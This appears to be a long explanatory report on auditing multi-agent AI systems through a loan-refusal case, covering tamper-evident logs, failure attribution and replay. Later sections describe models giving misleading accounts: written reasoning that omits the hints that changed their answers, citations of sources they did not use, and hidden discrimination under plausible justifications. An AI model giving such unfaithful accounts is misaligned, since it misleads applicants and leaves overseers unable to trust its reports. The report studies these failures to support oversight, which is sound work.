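The interval between seals matters more than the choice of witness. The *Agent Flight Recorder* system seals its log after every hundred events. At ten steps per application, the lender could process about ten applications before sending the witness a hash, and until then it could rewrite all of their records without contradicting anything the witness holds.

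### An intact record can still be false or incomplete

Integrity checks can prove that an entry has not changed since the software sealed it, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. The document reader's entry of 2,400 euros was wrong when the software wrote it, and a signed chain with an outside witness would preserve the wrong figure.

Shaw measured how entries go missing. The test system decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead and adds the decision to a hash chain. In one configuration, the database confirmed each entry shortly before storing it permanently. Over five runs, crashes destroyed the entries for seven decisions that the agents' software had already received, at least one in each run, and every chain still verified. A witness could not have helped with an entry that vanished before anyone sent its hash.

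The normal configuration stores each decision before returning it. If it cannot store a decision, it does not return it. Shaw tested this configuration in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached the agents' software was in the chain.

That order creates the opposite discrepancy. The system recorded 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the software had stopped waiting. An entry that permits the refusal letter therefore doesn't prove that the letter was sent, so the auditor also needs the mail software's record.

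The lender must also choose whether, when recording fails, the software blocks the action or lets it proceed and marks the gap. The product Shaw tested lets the action proceed by default. For a loan refusal, blocking is better, because an applicant loses little if the letter goes out an hour late.

### The cost of recording at the point of action

Checking and recording a tool call before it runs delays the agent. Nian and colleagues measured the delay with Aegis, a tool that intercepts each call, checks it against the rules and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so a person waiting for a loan decision would not notice the added delay.

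The checks and the network, rather than tamper evidence, probably account for most of those 8.3 milliseconds. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, hashing and signing added about 0.048 milliseconds to a typical event. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports 2.7 milliseconds per execution for a system that also checks permissions, including 0.8 milliseconds to seal the record.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent. If a loan application takes four tool calls, and each has an independent 1.2 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 5 per cent of applications would trigger at least one. Those applications would then need human review or stop unnecessarily. Six false alarms are too few for a precise estimate, and the test set of database queries, file reads and similar requests may not resemble a lender's traffic.

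A chain also limits how fast a system can record decisions, because each entry needs the hash of the one before. In Shaw's tests on a single laptop, one customer's chain sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second with tolerable delays, though one of the five repetitions reached only 19.4. If each loan application needs eight recorded decisions, the median allows about seven applications a second. Few lenders would reach that limit, but a firm that ran a single chain for many lenders might. Separate chains would ease the problem.

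### Recovering authorship when the logs are missing

A good record can still become separated from the text it describes. An employee might paste the income rating, the risk memo and the reviewer's note into one document without saying which agent wrote each part, and the lender might later lose the logs.

In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a way to tell from the text alone which agent wrote each part. Each agent has a secret key that shifts the probabilities of the tokens it can choose, by too little for a reader to notice. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the finished text and scores how well each stretch fits each key. Where the best-fitting key changes, one agent's text probably ends and another's begins.

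In the main evaluation, with four to six agents in different arrangements, the method assigned between 82 and 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. Two earlier watermarking methods, adapted to the task, scored between 74 and 84 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having a hidden signal of any kind. Two language models that guessed from the wording alone, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-v3.1, scored below 33 per cent. Newer models might do better, but the wording of agents built on the same model may differ too little to tell them apart.

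In a second, harder experiment, the researchers removed all agent names from the transcript and tested whether the procedures could still identify the agent responsible for a failure. Accuracy was between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent with the hidden signals, depending on the procedure, and between 0 and 4.2 per cent without them. Even with the names in place, the same procedures with hidden signals scored only between 33 and 54 per cent. A lender could use such a result to decide where to look first, but an answer that is wrong more than three times out of four cannot support a finding against anyone.

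The method works only if the agents already have the keys built in. It also requires control over how the model selects tokens, which a lender that rents its model from another company may not have. Heavy rewriting wears away the signal, and the researchers did not test the method against attempts to forge or remove that signal.

In the loan case, even perfect recovery of the hidden signal would not show which agent introduced the error. The signal would correctly identify the risk analyst as the author of the memo's sentence that puts the income at 2,400 euros, but the error came from the document reader. Only a record of how the figure passed between the agents could show that.

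## How engineers find the agent and the step at fault

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a system's wrong result. In the loan case, the document reader misread the income and the reviewer let the error through. To name one responsible step, an engineer needs a definition of responsibility. Researchers use two definitions, which can lead to different answers.

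### The decisive error and the point of no return

Most benchmarks look for the earliest decisive error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) explains that an error is decisive if correcting it would have made the failed run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps free to adjust. In the loan case, if the reader agent had read the payslip correctly, both analysts would have had the right income. A proper check by the reviewer would also have made the run succeed, but the reader agent's error came first, so the reader agent is responsible.

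Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t ends in failure }

By this definition, an early mistake does not count as the step at fault if a later component still has the job of correcting it. In the paper's example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice it two steps later, so the verifier is responsible. Likewise, the loan run could still have succeeded after the misreading, because the reviewer had yet to check the file. Once the reviewer passed the file, the run could no longer succeed, so the reviewer is responsible.

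However, the loan officer acted after the reviewer and could also have opened the payslip, so a literal reading of the formula places the fault at the officer's signature. Chen and colleagues narrow the formula by counting only later components that are "explicitly responsible for checking and correcting" the mistake. The lender's procedure determines whether that means the reviewer or the officer, and the trace may not contain that procedure.

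The decisive-error definition is hard to apply for a different reason. It requires knowing what would have happened with the correct income. If the refusal would have followed anyway, the misreading was an error but did not decide the outcome. The engineer therefore has to decide whether the failure is a false income in the memo or a refusal that should have been an approval.

A lender probably needs to repair both components, since a better reader makes fewer errors and a working reviewer catches those that remain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) marks the origin of a failure, the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure, and compares it with the decisive step that other annotators had marked. A report on the loan failure could put the origin at the reader's step and the missed recovery at the reviewer's, which would be more useful to a compliance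 team than naming only one component.

### What full records add

To test automated methods, researchers need failed runs where they already know which step was responsible. Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025, contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best results were 53.5 per cent for naming the right agent and 14.2 per cent for the right step.

Chen and colleagues argued that part of the problem lay in the logs, because Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. They found that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of its 184 failures from the outputs alone.

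The researchers' own benchmark, TraceElephant, adds the inputs, the tool results, the agents' configuration and the system's design. It covers three systems: Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task; Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists; and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. The researchers placed software between the agents and their language models to copy every request and response. Of 380 runs, 220 failed.

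Three people with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems labelled the failures. They first worked independently, then discussed every run that anyone had marked as uncertain until all three agreed, and finally checked some of one another's labels. The researchers measured agreement in the first round with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, so even experts with the whole record often disagreed about the step. According to the paper, the runs were also divided among the three annotators in the first round, so it is unclear how many received the second label needed to measure agreement.

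The best method that worked from the records alone let GPT-4o, now an old language model, look up individual steps as needed. It named the right agent in 65.9 per cent of failures and the right step in 30.3 per cent when the model also had the correct answer to the original task or the results of software tests. Without that help, the figures fell to 59.1 and 26.1 per cent. The lower figures are closer to a lender's situation, because nobody has a definitive list of which applicants should get a loan.

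The researchers then removed parts of the record to see which mattered.

| What the model could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata (configuration and system design) | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither inputs nor metadata | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Recorded inputs helped most in finding the step at fault. From the income analyst's rating alone, for example, an engineer could not tell whether the analyst had received 2,400 euros or had received 4,200 and misjudged it.

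Early errors were the hardest to find in Magentic-One runs. The method identified the step in 8 per cent of failures that began in the first third of a run, 19 per cent in the middle third and 52 per cent in the last. The researchers suggest that an early planning mistake may go unnoticed until something fails much later. The loan error also occurred early, at the second of ten steps, but a wrong figure that appears in the log at every hand-over should be easier to trace than a poor plan.

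### Newer models and the mechanistic study

Accuracy has risen considerably since 2025. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the transcripts from part of Who&When and asked them to identify the step at fault. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Right agent, long runs |
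| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 67.9% |

The percentages for long runs are all multiples of one twenty-eighth, which suggests that the test set had only 28 long runs. If so, Opus 4.8 found the step at fault in just one more run than Opus 5.

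The study's main question was whether models hold information about the faulty step that they leave out of their answers. As a model reads a transcript, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers took the hidden state at the end of each step and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to score it:

s(x) = w · x̂ + b

Here x̂ is the rescaled hidden state, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from runs whose faulty step is known. On a new run, the probe predicts that the highest-scoring step is the faulty one.

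The researchers tested seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The probes found the right step more often than any prompt did, for every model and on both short and long runs. With the largest model, Qwen 7B, the best prompt scored 14.3 per cent on short runs and the probe scored 47.6 per cent. On long runs, the figures were 7.1 and 28.6 per cent.

The researchers then tried to bring this information into the models' answers. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier text a model draws on, and the researchers looked for heads that tended to focus on the faulty step. They used a vote among these heads to choose a step, then fed that step into the heads with the most influence on the answer. This technique, which they call grafting, raised Qwen 7B's score from 14.3 to 30.2 per cent on short runs, but only from 7.1 to 10.7 per cent on long ones.

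Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models "know" more about the fault than they report. The grafting results partly support this, since the models' own answers improved. But the probes were trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark, an advantage the prompted models lacked. A probe might have learned what faulty steps in Who&When usually look like, even if the model had not identified the fault in a given run. The result may also matter less for larger models, because GPT-5.6 Terra and Opus 5 scored higher with an ordinary prompt than any of the probes on the small models. A lender that rents a model usually cannot read the hidden states that a probe needs.

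Guo and colleagues' method, BLADE, works from the transcript instead. It estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then examines those hand-overs to see whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In the loan case, the reader introduced the error and the analysts passed it on. If the reviewer accepted the figure without checking it, BLADE labels this "unverified adoption" and treats it as a possible new error.

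Across five test sets with 1,228 failures, BLADE identified the step at fault in 57.6 per cent of cases on average and the agent at fault in 66.8 per cent. The same underlying model, when asked directly about the whole transcript, averaged 52.0 and 60.3 per cent, so most of BLADE's accuracy came from the model. Giving the model the dependencies between steps had mixed results. Adding the findings about how agents used their sources raised step accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets where the researchers tested this. An investigator therefore needs more than a graph of where the income figure travelled.

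In a long record, a model may also settle on a plausible answer before it has read the rest. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, assembled 50 failures with a median record of 286,000 tokens. They repeatedly told each model to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read. Over four rounds, Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.471 to 0.608 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they only asked it to reconsider, it reached 0.479. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 under either instruction, so the search for new evidence does not explain every gain. On short records, where the model had already seen nearly everything, further rounds often turned correct answers into wrong ones, so an engineer with a ten-step loan run would do better to ask once.

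### When no single step is the right answer

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and the label may be doubtful. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every faulty step in 289 runs. They disagreed over which steps were at fault in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another would accept an agent that started by writing code. The paper argues that models score badly partly because benchmarks accept only one answer.

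The experts were deliberately given no guidance on what a correct strategy would be, which probably increased their disagreement. A lender can reduce such disagreement by writing down each agent's duties, such as the reviewer's checks against source documents.

In some failures, no step makes the outcome inevitable. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that handle airline and retail customers. After each change an agent made to the database, they tested whether the correct actions could still have completed the task. In one set of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1 per cent) contained a change that ruled out success. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while the task was still possible. Across other agents and benchmarks, the share of failures containing such a change ranged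 from 0 to 87.4 per cent.

When no such change exists, the benchmark labels the step where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. Always guessing the last step was therefore right in 67 to 96 per cent of cases on three of the test sets. When the researchers told a Mistral model about this labelling convention, its accuracy on one set rose from 41 to 85 per cent, so most of its apparent mistakes there had come from understanding the question differently. A lender that buys an attribution tool should ask which definition of the faulty step its accuracy figure uses, and what a blind guess would have scored.

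Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* replayed the start of successful runs exactly, injected one error into each and recorded the failure that followed, which produced 12,326 runs with a known faulty step. However, injected errors may be easier to find than natural ones. BLADE located 80.9 per cent of injected errors in runs of Magentic-One, but 31.0 per cent of the natural failures in a set built on the same system. Run length may account for part of that gap. According to *LongRCA Bench* (2026), runs average 7.5 steps in Who&When Pro and 22.2 in the original Who&When. LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 runs with natural failures, which average 156 steps.

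### Replaying the loan run

Engineers can read a trace to identify a suspect agent or step, then use a replay to test whether it affected the outcome. An engineer could replay the loan run as follows.

1. **Pin the versions.** Use the model versions, prompts, settings and tools from the day of the refusal, all of which the provenance record should list.
2. **Restore the inputs.** Load the original payslip and the recorded tool results. A new query to a credit register might return different data. Disconnect the mail software, so that no replay sends the applicant another letter.
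3. **Run the case unchanged.** Keep the reader's output at 2,400 euros and let the later agents work from it. Repeat this perhaps twenty times to get a baseline.
4. **Change one thing.** Replace the 2,400 with 4,200, leave everything before it as it was, and run the later agents another twenty times.
5. **Compare the outcomes.** Count the refusals in each group.

If refusals fell from 18 in 20 to 3 in 20, the misreading would count as a decisive error. If they fell only from 18 to 17, the reader would still need fixing, but something else in the file was probably causing the refusals.

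Engineers need to repeat the test because a single pair of runs can mislead them. If the risk analyst recommended refusal half the time regardless of income, one run at 2,400 euros and one at 4,200 would still produce a refusal followed by an approval a quarter of the time. The engineer would then wrongly conclude that the income had decided the case.

The engineer can test the other suspected agents in the same way. To test the reviewer, the engineer would keep the wrong income in the file and add an instruction to open the payslip. To find out how often the reader misreads this payslip, the engineer would run that step alone many times. Even 100 replays without a mistake would not rule out misreadings, because a reader that gets this payslip wrong 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of reading it correctly in all 100.

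Once the replay departs from the original run, it may also need inputs that were never recorded. If the income in the replay is 4,200 euros, the risk analyst might request a document that it didn't request the first time, so the record contains no answer. The engineer then has to query the live source or stop the replay there.

Chen and colleagues automated a shorter version of this procedure. A model proposed up to three suspect steps and the output that each should have produced. The software then replayed the run, changed the suspect step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. Step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, which means the method identified the right step in about six more of the 220 failures. The researchers stopped after three steps because longer replays introduced unrelated variation, and because many failures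 came from faults in a system's design that one correction could not fix. Improvement over three steps does not prove that the whole run would have succeeded. In the loan case, the replay would end when the orchestrator passed the income to the risk analyst, before anyone had written the memo.

Replay can also produce training data. *AgenTracer* used it, together with injected errors, to label failed runs and train a small attribution model. On Who&When, that model outperformed much larger ones from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18 per cent.

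*Verifying the Verifiers* reports a test of models that could run code and tests while they investigated a software agent's failure. The models had to classify the cause, for example as the agent's mistake or a defect in the task, which is easier than finding one step among many. The best setup, which used GPT-5.2 Codex, reached an agreement score of 0.833 with human labels, compared with 0.929 between the humans. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to defects in the task. A lender's tool would make the same error if it attributed the misreading to a blurred payslip when the payslip was legible.

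### Why the same input can give different outputs

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so identical inputs should give identical outputs, but the way computers round numbers sometimes makes the outputs differ.

Suppose a computer rounds every result to three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and stores 100. Adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it stores as 101. A language model performs billions of such operations, and although it keeps more digits, the order of addition can still change its results.

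The order of the additions can change because a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can affect how the hardware divides up the sums. The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable. When two tokens are almost equally probable, though, they can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may diverge. This is unlikely to affect how the reader processes a clear payslip, but it could change a memo on a borderline application from approval to refusal.

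Engineers can remove this source of variation by using routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though these usually run more slowly. They also have to keep the hardware and the rest of the software the same. A lender can do this if it runs an open model on its own machines. If it rents a model, it needs the provider to offer repeatable runs, and otherwise has to repeat each replay and report how often each outcome occurred. Exact repetition would make the misreading easier to investigate but would not make the reader more accurate.

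An unannounced update to a rented model is harder to deal with. The model name a lender uses may refer to whichever version the provider currently runs. If the provider replaces that version between the refusal and the replay, the reader might record 4,200 euros every time. The engineer could not then tell whether the original error was a rare accident or a regular fault that the update fixed.

Recording the exact version that answered would show the engineer that the model had changed, provided the company reports versions precisely enough, but it would not bring the old version back. The engineer can still run the unchanged and altered cases side by side on the new version. That comparison is fair, but it tests the lender's current system, which may weigh a low income differently from the version that handled the application. To keep the original test possible, the lender could require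 by contract that the old version stay available for as long as applicants can challenge decisions, or use an open model and store its own copy. If the old version is gone, the record can still prove that the reader wrote 2,400 euros, but nobody can measure how often that version would have made the same mistake.

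## What a complete record still leaves unexplained

Even a complete and well-protected record of the loan case can't show which of the applicant's details led to the refusal, because systems that decide in different ways can produce the same record. An engineer who has the model can rerun the case with a different income, but an applicant, an outside auditor or a court usually has only the record.

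### Two analysts, one record

Suppose the lender could be running either of two risk analysts. Analyst A refuses people with low incomes and would approve this applicant if their income were 4,200 euros. Analyst B ignores income and refuses everyone from the applicant's postcode. Both would receive the same file, make the same calculation and write the same memo, citing the low income and the eight months in the job.

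The two analysts differ only in how they would treat other files, so the trace would list the same inputs, tool calls and outputs for both. It would also name the analyst's version, but a version number identifies a model without showing how it decides.

| File | Analyst A | Analyst B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 euros, applicant's postcode | Refuses | Refuses |
| 4,200 euros, applicant's postcode | Approves | Refuses |
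| 2,400 euros, another postcode | Refuses | Approves |

The record covers only the top row, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether a corrected income would help. To find out, somebody has to run an altered file or examine the model's internals. Wang and colleagues point out that two different runs can have identical links between claims and evidence, and in this case even the complete traces match.

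Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved a version of this argument for providers that lie about their reasons. They compare such a provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and invents another reason. The provider makes the decision with a discriminating model, then builds a second model that ignores the forbidden features but gives this person the same answer. It then explains the second model instead of the first. Such a model always exists because it only has to match one decision. Half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore the forbidden features would match, since every model that refuses this person has a counterpart that gives everyone the opposite answer. A user who sees only one decision and its explanation therefore cannot detect the lie.

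The loan case could arise without anyone lying. Analyst B might have learned the postcode pattern from its training data, and might also have learned that refusal memos usually mention income.

One proposed remedy is to record an agent's reasons while it works. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two agents that check the same network component, one because its plan goes through the infrastructure layer by layer and the other because it recognised a code in an error message. The paper argues that nobody can, in general, reliably reconstruct such reasons from the saved state afterwards, so the agent should enter them in fixed fields at the time. This would make runs easier to compare. But the model would fill in these fields itself, so analyst B could enter "low income" there just as it did in the memo.

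### Missing information and a missing account

The applicant lacks information that someone with access to the model could get by submitting the file with an income of 4,200 euros and checking the result.

An engineer with the model, the full record and control over the hardware can in principle reproduce the run exactly and see every number that led to the refusal. But an eight-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, and no one could tell from a printout of them whether the postcode mattered. The engineer still needs an account of the refusal that is short enough to understand and accurate enough to predict what the model would do with a different file.

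Van Dort and Heuss (2026) show in *How Do LLMs Cite?* how much work even a small part of such an account takes. They studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, adds a citation after answering a simple factual question. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which changed whether the model added a citation.

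The model's decision to cite relied heavily on shallow matching, such as whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. Corrupting certain individual attention heads removed more than 60 per cent of the citation behaviour, but restoring any single head brought back only a small part of it. The researchers could not always tell whether a component made a citation more likely or only made the end of the sentence less likely. Even with full access to the model, they could only partly explain when it prints an opening bracket, which is a much simpler behaviour than recommending that a loan be refused.

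A contract or court order can provide missing information by giving someone access to the model, but it cannot provide an understandable explanation, which requires experiments or research. A lender that rents its model usually has only partial access, because it can submit altered files but cannot inspect the model's internals.

### What other applicants' files can show

Records of many applicants can provide some of the missing information without access to the model. If high earners from the applicant's postcode got loans, the lender cannot have been using analyst B.

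This comparison works only to the extent that income and postcode vary separately. In an extreme case, a branch has 200 files, 100 from each of two postcodes. In the applicant's postcode, 97 people earn less than 3,000 euros a month, and in the other, 98 earn more. If analyst A refuses everyone below 3,000 euros and analyst B refuses everyone from the applicant's postcode, they agree on 195 files. The auditor can use only the other five to tell the analysts apart, and those five people may also differ in their debts or in how long they have held their jobs. If income and postcode matched perfectly, no number of files would be enough to tell the analysts apart.

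A real model may combine dozens of details, so closely matched applicants are rare. The files also have to come from the same version of the system. Even a clear pattern would not show why a particular applicant was refused, because a system that is less likely to approve people from a certain postcode may still have refused this applicant over income.

An auditor who can submit invented applications can separate factors that usually occur together, but may need to submit many applications to do so. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. They swapped four sensitive features between customers: employment, age, sex and personal status, and whether the customer was a foreigner. Swapping all four changed 4.25 per cent of decisions on average, while swapping sex and personal status alone changed 0.27 per cent.

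Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that a tester would need 160 pairs for all four features together, and 2,555 for sex and personal status alone, to be 99 per cent confident of catching a model that uses them. A simpler calculation from the 4.25 per cent rate gives just over 100 pairs for all four, which is still far more than an applicant could submit. A single pair with different decisions proves that the sensitive features matter in those networks, but it does not prove this for a language model, because even identical runs can differ.

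### The limits of a detailed record

Nian and colleagues argue that interpretability is "largely captured by Record Fidelity", their measure of how much detail a log keeps about each action. If the log keeps every field, Analysts A and B both score 100 per cent, although only one of them would approve the applicant at the correct income. The measure therefore misses the difference that matters most to the applicant.

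This follows from the definition of record fidelity, which counts the fields an auditor needs to reconstruct a step's "externally meaningful effect". The framework does not aim to record every internal state of the model. The external effect of the risk analyst's work is a memo recommending refusal, and the log preserves that memo in full.

A detailed record can still rule out some reasons. If the lender had removed the address before the file reached the risk analyst, and the log contained the complete input, an auditor could show that the analyst never received the postcode. The auditor would also have to check for other details that reveal the area, such as the name of a local employer.

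*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes another use for detailed records, which is to check whether the evidence in the trace supports what an agent's next action assumes. In the loan case, this check could flag a reviewer that accepted the income as correct although the trace contained no comparison with the payslip. But it would give the same result for analysts A and B, because it uses only the trace.

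The gap also affects compliance. If a rule bans lenders from refusing people because of their postcode, and the postcode was in the input, the log cannot show whether the lender complied. By Nian and colleagues' standard, the finding would have to be "undecidable".

### Cited sources and used sources

A risk memo might cite the payslip for the income and the lender's credit policy for why eight months in a job matters. A reader can check whether each source supports the claim. It is harder to establish whether the model used the source, meaning that changing the source would have changed what the model wrote. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls the first property correctness and the second faithfulness, and reports that up to 57 per cent of citations in its experiment were unfaithful.

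In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed facts in models' sources to test whether the models used them. In the main test, they gave six open models questions, each with five retrieved passages. When a value such as a date appeared in both the passages and the model's answer, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

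Between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of those answers still carried a citation, roughly the same share as for answers from the passages. The share of answers from memory also depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For one model, it rose from 4.6 per cent for shifts of two to five years to 16.3 per cent for shifts of 120 to 200 years. The higher rates may therefore partly reflect a model's tendency to reject an implausible source.

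The researchers also tried an automatic checker that judges whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying answers the model gave from memory. This was partly due to a flaw in the checker, since the altered passages no longer contained the remembered value and a simple comparison of figures would have revealed the mismatch. In ordinary use, however, memory and source often agree, and then a check for support cannot show which one the model relied on.

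A model is very unlikely to have memorised this applicant's income, so the figure in its memo must have come from the file. But a general claim that people in new jobs default more often could have come from training data, even if the memo cites the lender's policy.

Small changes in a source's wording can also divert a citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still available. Planting words this way diverted 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 per cent on a fourth set based on other web pages.

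Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers showed no clear improvement. The study could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points. It measured how easily a planted phrase diverts a citation, so its figures do not give the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

Layout can also affect how often a source is cited. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved the searches of an agent built on GPT-5.4, changed how one source presented its facts, and had the agent write its answers again. The source received 0.50 more citations per answer with headings and lists than with continuous prose, although the wording also differed slightly. A payslip laid out as a table might therefore attract more citations than an employer's letter with the same figures, even if it had no more influence on the decision. In repeated identical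 runs, the agent changed 15 per cent of its decisions about whether to cite a source at all, so tests of citations need repeating too.

The models that Abbas and colleagues and Khan and Bhuyan tested are smaller than those a lender would probably use. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) suggests that larger models have similar problems. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received documents that included irrelevant material, their answers were relevant but often not supported by the documents. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 for citation faithfulness, compared with 0.758 for a system built to correct its citations. The researchers concluded that the two models answered mostly from memory. That is plausible, but the score measures how well the answers match the documents, not where the answers came from.

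A list of citations may also omit sources that influenced the answer. In one example in *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026), a small model cited the expected sources, but removing each document in turn showed that seven uncited documents affected the output and one cited document had little influence. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is, because it is a single case and the method sets its threshold so that about half the documents usually count as influential.

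The presence of a document in an agent's input also does not prove that the agent used it. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 runs in which software agents received notes from earlier work. Most of the notes were irrelevant, and 51 to 80 per cent of the relevant ones went unused, depending on the memory system. A language model made these judgements from the traces, so a note that influenced an agent without leaving a visible sign would probably count as unused.

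### Human reasons and the uses of justification

A human loan officer may also decide on an impression and find reasons afterwards. Appeal bodies still work from the written reasons and rarely investigate the psychology behind them. It can therefore seem unfair to demand a causal account of a model's decision when nobody demands one of a person's. On this view, the lender only needs to show that the refusal was justified.

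For many purposes that is enough, because people can check a justification against the evidence and the rules regardless of what produced it. The risk memo relies on an income of 2,400 euros, and anyone with the payslip can see that the figure is wrong. The refusal then loses its main support, whether the lender was running analyst A or analyst B. A second loan officer can apply the lender's rules to the correct income and make a new decision without knowing how the model works, which may be all this applicant needs.

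Justification is much less useful against hidden discrimination, because each decision can look reasonable on its own. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models, most of them from 2025, on 2,500 invented loan applications. They changed one characteristic at a time, kept the finances the same and compared the decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, only 12.4 per cent of its responses cited religion as a factor.

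Two applications in one pair differed only in a sentence about religion. The model treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A reviewer who read either response alone could have accepted it. Five of the seven models also favoured women, by between 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points, usually without giving gender as a reason. A lender's form wouldn't normally ask about religion, but a bank statement might show donations to a place of worship.

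People who suspect a human decision-maker of discrimination don't have to rely on stated reasons either. Le Merrer and Trédan describe how associations test bouncers by sending several people who differ only in the characteristic in question. A model is easier to test because it can process the same file twice with one detail changed, and the first attempt won't affect the second unless the system stores it. A loan officer would probably recognise the file. One model may also handle more applications than any officer, and a difference of 3.7 percentage points amounts to 37 approvals per thousand applications. It is therefore reasonable to expect stronger evidence about the model than about the officer.

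A justification can also mislead an engineer trying to prevent the next error. Suppose the lender repairs the document reader after the mistaken refusal, and the next applicant from the same postcode earns 5,000 euros. An engineer who relied on the memo would expect an approval. Analyst A would approve the loan, but analyst B would refuse it and might write a memo that cites only the applicant's short time in the job.

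## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it decided

Before the risk analyst writes its memo, it may produce a longer text in which it works through the file. It might start with the income of 2,400 euros, compare the repayment with it, weigh the eight months in the job and recommend refusal. This text resembles an explanation more than anything else in the trace does, but it is one only if it reflects what drove the recommendation.

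*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for written reasoning to show how a model decided, based on the path from the prompt (P) through the reasoning (C) to the answer (A), or P → C → A. The reasoning must contain the relevant information from the prompt, it must affect the answer, and nothing important in the prompt may bypass the reasoning and affect the answer directly. Analyst B, which refuses everyone from one postcode but writes about income, fails the third condition. Researchers cannot detect such a failure from a single transcript, so they change the prompt or the reasoning and check what happens to the answer.

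### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. They might add that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that such cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

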